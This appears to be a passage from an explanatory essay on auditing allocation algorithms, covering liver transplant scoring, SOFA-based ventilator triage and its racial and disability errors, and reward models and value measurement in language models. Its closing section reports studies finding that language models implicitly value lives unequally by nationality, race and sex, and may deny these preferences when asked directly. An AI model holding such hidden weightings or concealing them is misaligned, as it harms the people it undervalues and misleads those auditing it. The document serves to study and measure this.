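A health service that wanted to prevent as many deaths on the list as possible could defend the five-year limit, because the older patient is likely to die sooner and the younger one may live long enough to get another liver. But that defense works only if young patients move up the list as they get sicker, and some evidence suggests that they don't move up far enough. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how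 ill". A 2024 modeling study by Attia and others, quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that some older patients not sick enough to qualify for the list would have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year limit underestimates what younger patients gain, and that the model did not account for how a long wait affects a young person's career and family. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

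#### Cancer as a sign of good health

The score had a separate problem with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer than for otherwise similar patients without it. A patient expected to survive longer without a transplant gets a lower score, so for roughly the first three years the model rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

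The scheme uses one set of equations for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, fitted to different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, which would make their equations predict longer survival. The difference became visible only when researchers entered the same patient into both sets of equations.

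Similarly, an earlier model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they did well, so the prediction was correct for patients who received that care. Using it to justify withholding intensive care would have been dangerous. An auditor should therefore ask what care people were getting when the target was recorded, because a good outcome under treatment doesn't show that someone can do without it.

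#### What the transplant service changed

When statisticians tried to update the score's estimates, unexpected results led them to examine which year's registrations the model used as its baseline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records a decision to use the most recent group, from 2013 to 2016, rather than the earliest. The new estimates, meant to correct the disadvantage to cancer patients, took effect on October 4, 2022. In May 2023 the service also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the equations for patients without cancer, even though that factor was statistically significant. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

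The scheme's overall results are mixed. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found it saved more lives than the old system, but they suspect the gain came from measuring need better or from sharing livers nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the range was 10% to 11%. The years under the scheme include the pandemic, when the service suspended it for over three months, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score. The figures also combine patients of all ages, so they don't show whether younger patients did better or worse.

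A formal review began in 2025. In April, seven patient organizations asked it to reconsider age and the five-year limit, and to include quality of life. Some patients have a poor quality of life but are in no immediate danger of dying, and a target based on survival can't reflect their need. One patient whose itching made sleep almost impossible waited two years for a transplant. The scheme makes some allowance for such conditions by sending about 10% of livers, chosen at random, to a separate list. This quota fixes how many livers the group gets without measuring how much they need them.

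The review's draft report recommended that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a score based on need that accounts for more than the risk of death. PSC Support's *NLOS* (September 2025) welcomed all of this but complained that the service had still not made changes agreed more than five years earlier. The policy that took effect on October 3, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), kept the scheme. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out changes from the review.

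Removing age from the score would not by itself fix the target. If the two patients in the table had identical test results, a score without age would treat them as equal, and the younger one's extra years would still not count. Test results that vary with age could also bring back some of the difference in scores. The service may accept this if it wants a score based on need, but if it still wants to maximize life-years, it has to estimate survival beyond five years, even roughly. Setting every gain after year five to zero is also an estimate, and for a 30-year-old it is almost certainly less accurate.

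### When a disability looks like acute illness

The liver score leaves out part of the benefit. A triage score can have the opposite problem, with a sensible target and a wrong measurement of the patient. SOFA takes its nervous system grade from the Glasgow Coma Scale. A clinician gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert patient gets 15, and a completely unresponsive one gets 3. SOFA converts the total into a grade:

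| Coma scale | SOFA grade |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 13 to 14 | 1 |
| 10 to 12 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 |
| Below 6 | 4 |

The scale assumes that the patient could speak and move normally before the illness. Suppose a patient has a lifelong disability and understands everything but doesn't speak and can't move their arms or legs. This patient is awake and gets 4 points for the eyes, but only 1 each for speech and movement. SOFA converts the total of 6 to grade 3. The patient also has pneumonia, with a grade of 3 for the lungs and 1 for circulation.

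| Organ system | Without a correction | With a baseline correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 |
| Nervous system | 3 | 0 |
| Liver, kidneys and blood clotting | 0 | 0 |
| SOFA score | 7 | 4 |

Under White and Lo's points table, the uncorrected score of 7 puts this patient in the second band, and the corrected score of 4 puts them in the first. Without the correction, a patient with the same pneumonia and no disability goes ahead of this one, as does a patient with slightly worse organ failure and a score of 5. New York's protocol puts both 4 and 7 in the top tier, so the error makes no difference. It would matter if the patient's other organs were worse and scored 5 points, because the error would raise the total to 8, which is outside the top tier. The auditor therefore has to test the error at several levels of illness.

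Revised triage plans in states such as Utah require hospitals to adjust the score for disability, but it is hard to say exactly how. The obvious method, subtracting the grade the patient had before the illness, gives 3 − 3 = 0 here, but it can hide a serious illness. If the same patient falls into a deep coma and their eyes no longer open, the coma scale drops from 6 to 3 and the SOFA grade rises from 3 to 4. Subtraction then leaves a grade of 1, which suggests a mild problem, because the patient's grade could rise by only one point.

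A better method is to ask what has changed. A relative or caregiver can describe how the person normally communicates, perhaps by eye movements or with a device, and the clinician can judge whether they still do so. Intensive care staff already adjust similarly for sedated patients, often by using the patient's responses from before sedation. This takes judgment, so the hospital should record the person's usual level, the source of that information and both versions of the score.

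More training data would not automatically fix this error. A low coma score predicts death for most patients, so a model might learn that rule and apply it to the few whose score is always low because of a long-standing disability. If its inputs included long-standing disability, the model could learn a separate relationship for these patients, but it would need enough of them in the training data.

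### Targets made from people's preferences

The training targets discussed so far come from records of costs, deaths or clinical signs. Developers of language models often have no such record of what a good answer is, so they ask raters to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. These choices are the training target for a reward model, which learns to predict them. The reward model then serves as the objective for the language model, which learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

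Developers usually pool everyone's choices and train the reward model without data on who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

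The reason is fairly simple. The standard model predicts that people will choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(R_a - R_b)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If training compares every pair equally often, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(R_a - R_b)$$

for each answer $a$, where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who actually prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the Borda count, apart from dividing by the number of other answers. The right side is larger for answers with a higher reward, so the two rankings must agree.

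A Borda count records how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose a housing agency trains an assistant to explain its decisions, using 100 raters. Ninety can see, and an explanation with a chart is worth 1 unit more to each of them than plain text. The other ten are blind and can't use the chart, so plain text is worth 20 units more to each of them.

| | Chart | Plain text |
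|---|---|---|
| People who prefer it | 90 | 10 |
| Advantage to each of them | 1 | 20 |
| Total advantage | 90 | 200 |

Plain text does more good in total, but the reward model scores the chart higher because 90% of the raters chose it. Choosing the chart is justified only if $10 \times 20 \times w \le 90$, where $w$ is the weight given to a blind person's benefit relative to the same benefit to someone else. That weight can be at most 0.45, even though every rater answered honestly and none of them chose it.

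The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds nine wordier versions of the plain text, which everyone likes less than the original. The sighted raters still prefer the chart to all of them, and the blind raters prefer any of them to the chart, so the chart's Borda count stays at 0.9. Plain text now beats nine answers unanimously and loses to the chart with 10% of the vote, so its count rises from 0.1 to 9.1/10, or 0.91. The reward model now scores plain text above the chart, although nobody's preferences have changed. Borda counts can therefore differ from majority rule and sometimes protect a minority. Here they do so only because of which answers happened to be included, so an auditor needs to know how the developer chose the pairs.

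In practice, people's choices are somewhat random, and someone who cares strongly may choose more consistently. That gives the reward model a little information about intensity, but not much, because a person who already chooses the same answer every time can't show a stronger preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a model of noisy choices to compare the highest average welfare a system could achieve with the average that training delivers. With standard methods, the highest average can exceed the delivered one by a factor that, in the worst case, grows exponentially as choices become less random. For some ways of choosing which pairs of answers to compare, that factor has no limit. Nash learning from human feedback does much better, with a worst-case factor that grows only in proportion to how consistent choices are. These worst cases don't show how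 much welfare any existing model loses.

Shirali and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that a single model serves different types of users best by maximizing their average reward, but that training it to do so requires some information about who made each choice. Even a small amount improved the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a method that can work without this information, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagree, but not which group is losing. To find that out, the auditor needs to know each rater's group and ask raters how much the difference between the answers matters to them.

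### Comparing the target with other measures of need

To check a model's target, the auditor first identifies the exact database field, the time period, and how the developer handled people who left or died. Public descriptions often focus on the inputs. Narayanan and colleagues found that the health service publicized the list of patient and donor characteristics in its liver score, while a 2024 paper about the algorithm mentioned the five-year limit but not its effect on younger patients. Deleting age, race or disability from the inputs won't correct a target that undercounts a group's need.

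The auditor then picks several other measures of need and compares them between groups among people with similar scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. These measures shouldn't share the target's likely fault. If disabled people may have trouble getting appointments, for example, a count of diagnoses is a poor check on cost, because people need appointments to get diagnoses too. In this invented example, software predicts health care costs, and all the patients have about the same score.

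| Measure | Disabled patients | Others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost per year | $9,000 | $9,000 | 1.0 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncontrolled blood pressure, tested at home | 36% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Days per month too ill for usual activities | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Deaths within a year | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |

The first two rows would reassure an auditor who stopped there. The other three come from a home survey and death records, which don't depend on visits to a doctor, and each is 1.5 times as high for disabled patients. If their true need is also 1.5 times as high, each unit of it has a weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

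Measures from outside the health system can also be wrong. Some people describe the same symptoms as more serious than others do, and a small group may have too few deaths in a year to compare. A permanent disability may limit someone's usual activities without making them ill, so counting those limits as illness would repeat the coma scale error. When the measures agree, as they do here, a single shared error is less likely to explain the result. If they disagree, the auditor should report each ratio separately, since an average would hide the disagreement.

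These comparisons show a gap in need. To estimate the gap in benefit, the auditor should use evidence on who benefits, where it exists. Where it doesn't, the auditor can at least retrain the model on each measure and count how many people in each group enter or leave the selected list. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had the patients' records. A hospital that buys software from a vendor usually has its own patients' records, so it can compare the groups' needs at equal scores even if the vendor won't reveal how the model works.

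No standard threshold defines how large a gap should count as a failure. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether models already in use will worsen disparities. The auditor should therefore decide which measures to use, and how large a gap would require action, before looking at the results. Otherwise a hospital that is happy with its software could choose recorded diagnoses as the measure and stop at the second row.

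## Replaying the rule on past patients

An auditor can estimate who would have gone without treatment by replaying the rule on past patients. Comparing people with equal scores shows whether a score understates one group's need, but it doesn't show who would have gone untreated, which also depends on how many ventilators there were and who else was waiting.

The most useful patients are those a hospital treated during a surge in which it came close to rationing ventilators but never had to. All of them got a ventilator, so the auditor knows who survived with one. The auditor then supposes that the hospital had fewer ventilators, ranks the patients each day as the rule requires, and records who would have gone without. Anyone on that list who actually survived counts as an avoidable death, because the auditor assumes that patients who need a ventilator die without one. Many rules break ties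 by lottery, so a computer repeats the process thousands of times and averages the results.

Most early replays sorted each patient only once. But under most triage plans, clinicians reassess patients after a trial period and take ventilators away from those who aren't improving. A replay that leaves out this reassessment can miss most of a rule's effect.

### New York's guideline in the spring of 2020

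*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replayed New York State's 2015 guideline, including reassessment, on patients from one hospital system. The system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and the simulated crisis began when demand passed 250, or 95% of them. The crisis lasted 15 days on average and involved 674 patients, about 164 of whom (24%) lost a ventilator or never got one.

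The guideline's purpose was to save the most lives, but it tended to move ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive. Triage teams would have taken ventilators from about 154 patients, 71 of whom survived in reality, and given them to 154 others, 53 of whom survived. That is a net loss of about 18 lives, although the gap in survival rates could be due to chance (P = 0.06).

About 95% of the losses came at reassessment. The guideline's lowest category included everyone with a very high SOFA score and many patients who had been on a ventilator for a week or more without improving. Selection within that category was random. Nearly half of those who lost out had been ventilated for at least seven days and had a moderate score, or a low one that wasn't falling. In reality, 61% of them survived. Patients whose disability slows their recovery are especially at risk, as they are under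 White and Lo's trial periods.

Walsh and colleagues then split the lowest category by current SOFA score, so that the sickest patients in it lost their ventilators first. More patients went without a ventilator (188), but only 25% of them would have survived with one, so avoidable deaths fell from about 73 to 47. The team tested this change on the same patients, so it still needs to be tested on patients from other hospitals.

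#### A framework for comparing eight rules

Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, extended the method to a lottery, first-come first-served, both versions of New York's guideline, and protocols from Maryland, Pittsburgh, Saskatchewan and the University of California. At 10 a.m. on each simulated day, the program counts the patients and available ventilators. Under most of the protocols, patients partway through a trial period keep their ventilators, and the program ranks everyone else. New York reassesses patients on days 2 and 5 and every two days after that, while Pittsburgh and Saskatchewan reassess them every three days. First-come first-served has no reassessment, so patients keep a ventilator until they recover, die or move to another form of life support.

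The crisis again starts when 250 ventilators are in use, and it ends after two consecutive days with some to spare. This window excludes patients who arrived before or after the shortage, whose outcomes would blur the comparison. However, the threshold of 250 is a choice. It was only 72% of the highest number of ventilators the hospitals used, so they found about 100 more when they had to. A higher threshold would give a shorter crisis and fewer losses, so an auditor should repeat the replay with several thresholds.

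A replay can also test only the parts of a rule that a program can compute. Walsh and colleagues could not code New York's exclusion for any other condition that causes near-immediate death, or the mortality estimates that replaced SOFA in Pittsburgh's 2021 policy. An auditor should list the omitted criteria, because clinicians would still have to apply them in a real crisis.

The team ran each rule 10,000 times using data on 2,365 ventilated patients, but the paper gives no results for survival or disparities, which the team plans to publish separately. There is little other evidence. Nates, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Society of Critical Care Medicine Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care*, reviewed the research on intensive care triage for a 21-member panel, which made one conditional recommendation and five statements of "no recommendation".

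### When the same score means different risks

A replay shows who loses a ventilator. To find out whether a flaw in the score is responsible, the auditor checks its calibration, which is how closely predicted death rates match observed ones, for each group. In this invented example, a score of 6 or 7 predicts a 25% death rate, and an 8 or 9 predicts 30%. The hospital has enough ventilators only for patients who score 7 or lower.

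| Score | Gets a ventilator? | Deaths, all patients | Deaths, larger group | Deaths, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | Yes | 150 of 600 (25%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| 8 to 9 | No | 180 of 600 (30%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The predicted death rates are exactly right for all patients together, but too high for the smaller group. Members of that group with a score of 8 or 9 have an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator, yet the rule ranks them below members of the larger group with a 73% chance. If nobody survives without a ventilator, the rule gives the survival of these lower-ranked patients at most 0.73/0.80, or 91%, of the weight it gives the survival of the patients ranked above them.

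Miller, Han and colleagues looked for this pattern in 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, 2021). They found these death rates within the SOFA bands of the Pittsburgh policy.

| SOFA score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 6 to 8 | 10.9% | 12.4% |
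| 9 to 11 | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 12 or more | 47.7% | 50.1% |

Black patients in the top two bands died less often than White patients with the same priority. Black patients with scores of 9 to 11 died more often than White patients, but that difference could be due to chance. Black patients were almost eight years younger on average, which explains part of their better survival, but a smaller difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. The clearest problem was the kidney grade, which depends on the level of creatinine in the blood. That level is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equally good kidney function.

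To estimate how many people this would affect, Miller and colleagues raised the cutoff for Black patients until those who qualified had the same death rate as White patients who qualified. This took two SOFA points. By that measure, 15.6% of Black patients would wrongly miss the top tier in a severe shortage under Pittsburgh's cutoff, compared with 9.0% under New York's and 6.5% under Maryland's. In a mild shortage under Pittsburgh's bands, the figure was 2.3%, but that was more than half of the Black patients turned away.

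These figures probably overstate how many Black patients would lose to someone with a worse prognosis, because the method matches the average death rate of everyone who qualifies, and most of them are far from the cutoff. Just beyond the cutoff, at scores of 6 to 8, the death rates differed by only 1.5 percentage points. An auditor should also compare patients near the cutoff, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health care cost software.

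*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients, and it wrongly excluded 9.4% of Black patients from the highest priority group. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the error.

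The same study tested a more detailed score based on laboratory results. It was better at discrimination, which means ranking patients who die above patients who survive. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked them correctly 76% of the time, against 68% for SOFA. But like SOFA, it overestimated deaths among Black patients. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, a widely used score called APACHE IVa had almost the same discrimination for Black patients (0.87) as for White patients (0.86), yet it overestimated deaths most among Black and Hispanic patients. A vendor who reports only discrimination for each group has therefore not shown that the groups face the same cutoff.

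### Why studies of race disagree

Not every study found a disparity. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) scored 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals between May and July 2020, using a points table much like White and Lo's. Based on each patient's worst score, 7.7% of Black patients and the same share of White patients fell into the lowest priority group. After adjustment, Black and White patients had the same average score, with a margin of error of about 12%.

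This is good evidence that the rule would not have given more Black patients the lowest priority at those hospitals. But, as Miller and colleagues point out, Gershengorn and colleagues compared scores without checking survival at each score. If equal shares of two groups lose their ventilators, but the patients who lose them in one group were twice as likely to survive with them, that group has twice the rate of avoidable deaths. The two studies are compatible, because SOFA scores were also distributed almost equally in Miller's data, where 66.9% of Black patients and 68.0% of White patients were in Pittsburgh's top band.

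*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) found that a score used in Boston gave Black patients lower priority, though it had no clear fault. Six hospitals had scored 498 intensive care patients in April and May 2020 in case they had to ration care. The lowest priority group included 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of all other patients. The score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, though with only 79 Black patients the study could have missed a difference. Riviello and colleagues suggest that Black patients were sicker when they arrived, and 72% of Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. If that explanation is right, a more accurate score would not remove the gap, and a hospital would have to decide whether to correct for the causes of the illness,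 for example by adjusting for neighborhood disadvantage.

The cutoff made a large difference in the same data. For the 244 patients on ventilators, Riviello and colleagues compared a severe shortage, in which only the highest priority group would get ventilators, with a milder one, in which only the lowest priority group would go without.

| | Avoidable deaths, Black patients | Avoidable deaths, all others |
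|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage | 18 of 41 (44%) | 58 of 203 (29%) |
| Milder shortage | 2 of 41 (5%) | 6 of 203 (3%) |

Someone who ran only the milder scenario would have reported no significant disparity. Even the 44% is imprecise, since with 41 patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 59%.

Results also vary with the hospital. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* replayed six rules on 3,707 ventilated admissions in Rochester, New York, with one ventilator for every two patients. Every rule except the lottery gave ventilators to a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. Black patients there were younger than White patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores. The researchers suspect that Black and Hispanic patients in worse social circumstances may have been more likely to go to the area's other large hospital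 system. An audit of one hospital can therefore miss a disparity that would appear in regional data.

Tie-breaking rules explain some of the rest. In Rochester, 86% of patients had SOFA scores low enough for New York's top tier, so a lottery settled most cases and the groups got nearly equal shares. Ranking patients by age instead gave ventilators to 60% of Black patients and 47% of White patients. The Miami policy would have broken ties first by conditions that affect short-term recovery and then by age, but Gershengorn and colleagues did not test these tie-breakers. Since 69% of their patients never left the top priority group, the tie-breakers would have decided most cases in a severe shortage.

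The period also matters, because Miller's patients were in hospital years before COVID-19. Among COVID-19 patients at Yale, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found higher SOFA scores for Black patients but no significant difference in deaths, as an auditor would expect if SOFA still overestimated their risk. Adding age to SOFA may help. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so improved calibration across racial groups at 22 hospitals during the pandemic, although some disparities remained. A hospital that made this change would reduce some racial error but explicitly penalize patients for being older.

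### What a replay leaves out

The assumption that everyone without a ventilator dies can make the wrong rule look best. In the two-bed ward, giving the beds to A and B saves an average of 1.6 people under this assumption, and giving them to B and C saves 1.25. But A has a 60% chance of surviving without a bed. If we count everyone who survives, with or without a bed, the first choice leaves an average of 1.75 survivors and the second leaves 1.95. Replaying the rule under this assumption repeats the hospital's original mistake of confusing a good prognosis with a large benefit.

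Riviello and colleagues defend the assumption for their own patients, whom doctors had put on ventilators only after other treatments failed. It is harder to defend for intensive care beds in general. In the 2026 framework, Walsh and colleagues also tried assuming that 10% or 30% of the patients who actually survived would have survived without a ventilator. This tests how much the totals depend on the assumption, but it gives all of these patients the same chance of surviving without a ventilator, so it doesn't show whether the rule favors people who need one least.

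Missing data can make a patient look healthier than they were, in a replay as much as in a real ranking. The New York study counted missing SOFA grades as normal, and about half of the daily scores lacked at least one grade. Among patients in the top category when they went on a ventilator, 31% lacked three or more grades. Only 20% of the patients lacking that many grades survived, half the rate for the category as a whole.

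The recorded deaths also reflect decisions that doctors and families made. Suppose doctors were quicker to withdraw treatment from disabled patients. More of those patients would die, a score that predicted their deaths would look accurate, and a replay would count few of the deaths as avoidable. The 2026 framework doesn't separate patients who came off a ventilator because they had recovered from those who came off it to die in comfort. An auditor should separate them where the records allow, and rerun the analysis without the patients whose treatment was stopped by choice.

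A replay of hospital records cannot include people who never reached the hospital. It also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under the rule. Once a rule is in force, doctors might put patients on ventilators earlier to secure them a place in line, or record borderline scores more generously, and some disabled people might avoid the hospital. The auditor can look for such changes only by monitoring the rule in use.

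### How little the data show about disability

None of these studies reports avoidable deaths for disabled patients, although disability complaints did much to change the rules they tested. Gershengorn and colleagues had no data on disability. Riviello and colleagues used a social vulnerability index that includes disability, but it scores neighborhoods rather than patients, so a disabled person in a wealthy area counts as not vulnerable.

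The New York study did list diagnoses. Its 674 patients included 19 with dementia, five with quadriplegia, five with Parkinson's disease, two with multiple sclerosis and none with ALS. These groups are too small to give reliable separate results. If two of the five patients with quadriplegia had lost their ventilators, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 34%, an auditor would need about 150 patients with the disability, even with unlimited data on everyone else. Finding that many would usually require combining records from many hospitals.

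For the 2026 framework, Walsh and colleagues searched patients' charts for details such as cognitive test results and frailty scores. Searching charts is slow, but diagnosis codes alone don't show how a condition affects someone. Neither charts nor codes help if the relevant measurement is missing. Nervous system grades were among the grades most often missing in the New York records, and counting missing grades as normal hides the coma scale's error for patients with speech or movement impairments.

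An auditor with data on too few disabled patients can still estimate what that error would do. One way is to raise the nervous system grade of a random sample of patients by the amount the disability would add, leave their outcomes unchanged, and rerun the rule. The increase in avoidable deaths measures the harm the error would cause to patients with the same prognosis, but not how many real patients it affected.

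### What the auditor should publish

For each group, the auditor should report the share of patients who got a ventilator and kept it as long as they needed it, the share who died, and the share whose deaths were avoidable. The auditor should report these shares at several levels of shortage, and for a lottery and first-come, first-served as well as for the rule. This invented replay has 100 disabled patients and 900 others, with enough ventilators for 700. With no shortage, 40% of each group would die.

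| | Access | Deaths | Avoidable deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage rule** | | | |
| Disabled patients | 55% | 65% | 25% (18 to 34) |
| Others | 72% | 50% | 10% (8 to 12) |
| **Lottery** | | | |
| Disabled patients | 70% | 58% | 18% (12 to 27) |
| Others | 70% | 58% | 18% (16 to 21) |
| **First-come first-served** | | | |
| Disabled patients | 62% | 63% | 23% (16 to 32) |
| Others | 71% | 57% | 17% (15 to 20) |

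The rule causes 115 avoidable deaths and the lottery 180, so the rule saves 65 more people overall. But it causes seven more deaths among disabled patients than the lottery does. A hospital that published only the total, or only the gap between the groups, would hide one of these results.

The lottery comparison matters because a gap doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off. In Boston's milder shortage, the score led to eight avoidable deaths and a lottery to 23, with no consistent sign that either was better for any one racial group. In Rochester, ranking by exact SOFA score saved 41 more Black patients per thousand than a lottery would have, 45 more Hispanic patients and 12 more White patients. New York's three tiers saved 16, 11 and 14 more, respectively. New York's rule was more equal, but it saved fewer Black and Hispanic patients than exact ranking did.

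The ranges need careful reading because a replay has two sources of uncertainty. Repeating a lottery thousands of times removes nearly all the randomness in the draws, but none of the uncertainty from having few patients. In the Rochester study, the survival rate under the lottery ranges from 36.25% to 36.30%, while the survival rate with no shortage ranges from 70.8% to 74.2% because the number of patients is limited. The study's estimate that New York's rule saves 9 to 13 more Hispanic patients per thousand comes from 152 admissions, so the actual difference is fewer than two people. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the auditor should draw a new sample of patients from the records for each repetition, run every rule on it, and report how much the difference between the rules varies.

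## Measuring the weights in language models that have no written objective

An auditor can replay past cases only if there is an explicit rule to apply to them. When a hospital asks a general-purpose language model which of two patients should get a bed, the model has no points table or formula to examine, and the raters who helped train it probably never considered who should get a ventilator. An auditor can still infer weights from the model's choices, much as inverse optimization infers them from an official's past decisions. The auditor can also give the model thousands of invented cases, which is rarely possible with officials, but the model's answers depend heavily on how the auditor asks.

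### From forced choices to exchange rates

The best-known method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

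They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that the language model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

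The last step turns utilities into numbers of people. For each group $X$, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ of its members:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Because utility is logarithmic in the number of people saved, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1. The implied exchange rate between two groups is the number of people in one group whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person in the other.

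Suppose the fitted curves are $0.5 \ln N + 1.0$ for nondisabled people and $0.5 \ln N + 0.6$ for disabled people, and every $\sigma$ is 0.4. Saving one nondisabled person has a utility of 1.0 and saving one disabled person has a utility of 0.6, so the model should choose the first about 76% of the time. To find the exchange rate, set the two utilities equal:

$$0.5 \ln N + 0.6 = 1.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$$

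Saving 2.2 disabled people therefore counts as much as saving one nondisabled person, which gives disabled people a relative weight of about 0.45.

The result is very sensitive to the slope, $a$. If both slopes were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 0.4 would give $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. With a slope that low, the model's choices barely depend on how many people survive, so an enormous ratio may reflect indifference to numbers more than strong partiality. If the slopes differ, the ratio also changes with the size of the groups. With a slope of 0.4 for disabled people and 0.5 for everyone else, the exchange rate is 2.7 disabled people per nondisabled person when one nondisabled person is at stake, but 8.6 when a hundred are. An auditor who receives a single ratio should ask for the slopes and group sizes behind it.

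### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. The fitted utilities would mean little without some such consistency.

The most quoted result concerned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, whose choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Nigerian lives ranked highest of the 11 nationalities and American lives lowest. The paper notes that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, so an auditor could not rely on asking about its principles to find the pattern.

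In October 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method and found that the pattern persisted in models newer than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one eighth as much as saving a Black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued the nonwhite groups almost equally but valued white people only about one twentieth as much. Every model favored women over men, although Claude Haiku 4.5 still valued a man about two thirds as much as a woman. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating races and sexes equally.

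In the rerun, the ratio between undocumented immigrants and US immigration agents was about 7,000 to 1. An auditor who sees such a figure should check whether it comes from asking the model to choose between one person and thousands or from extrapolating the fitted curve.

### When saving one group means losing the other

The original question did not state what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. A reader may take it as a choice between two rescues, or as a question about which news is more welcome. On the second reading, a difference between countries could be reasonable. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good because malaria is common there, while the same news from the United States is partly bad because it suggests an outbreak.

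A critic tested the effect of this ambiguity by rerunning the experiment on GPT-4o with the released code. The new version made it explicit that if one group survives, the other dies.

| Implied exchange rate | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

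The ranking of the three nationalities stayed the same, but the ratios were much smaller. The critic doubted that the method, given its noise, could reliably distinguish 1.4 to 1 from equality. Still, a ratio of 1.7 to 1 would be serious in a hospital, because it would give one group's survival about 0.6 times the weight of another's.

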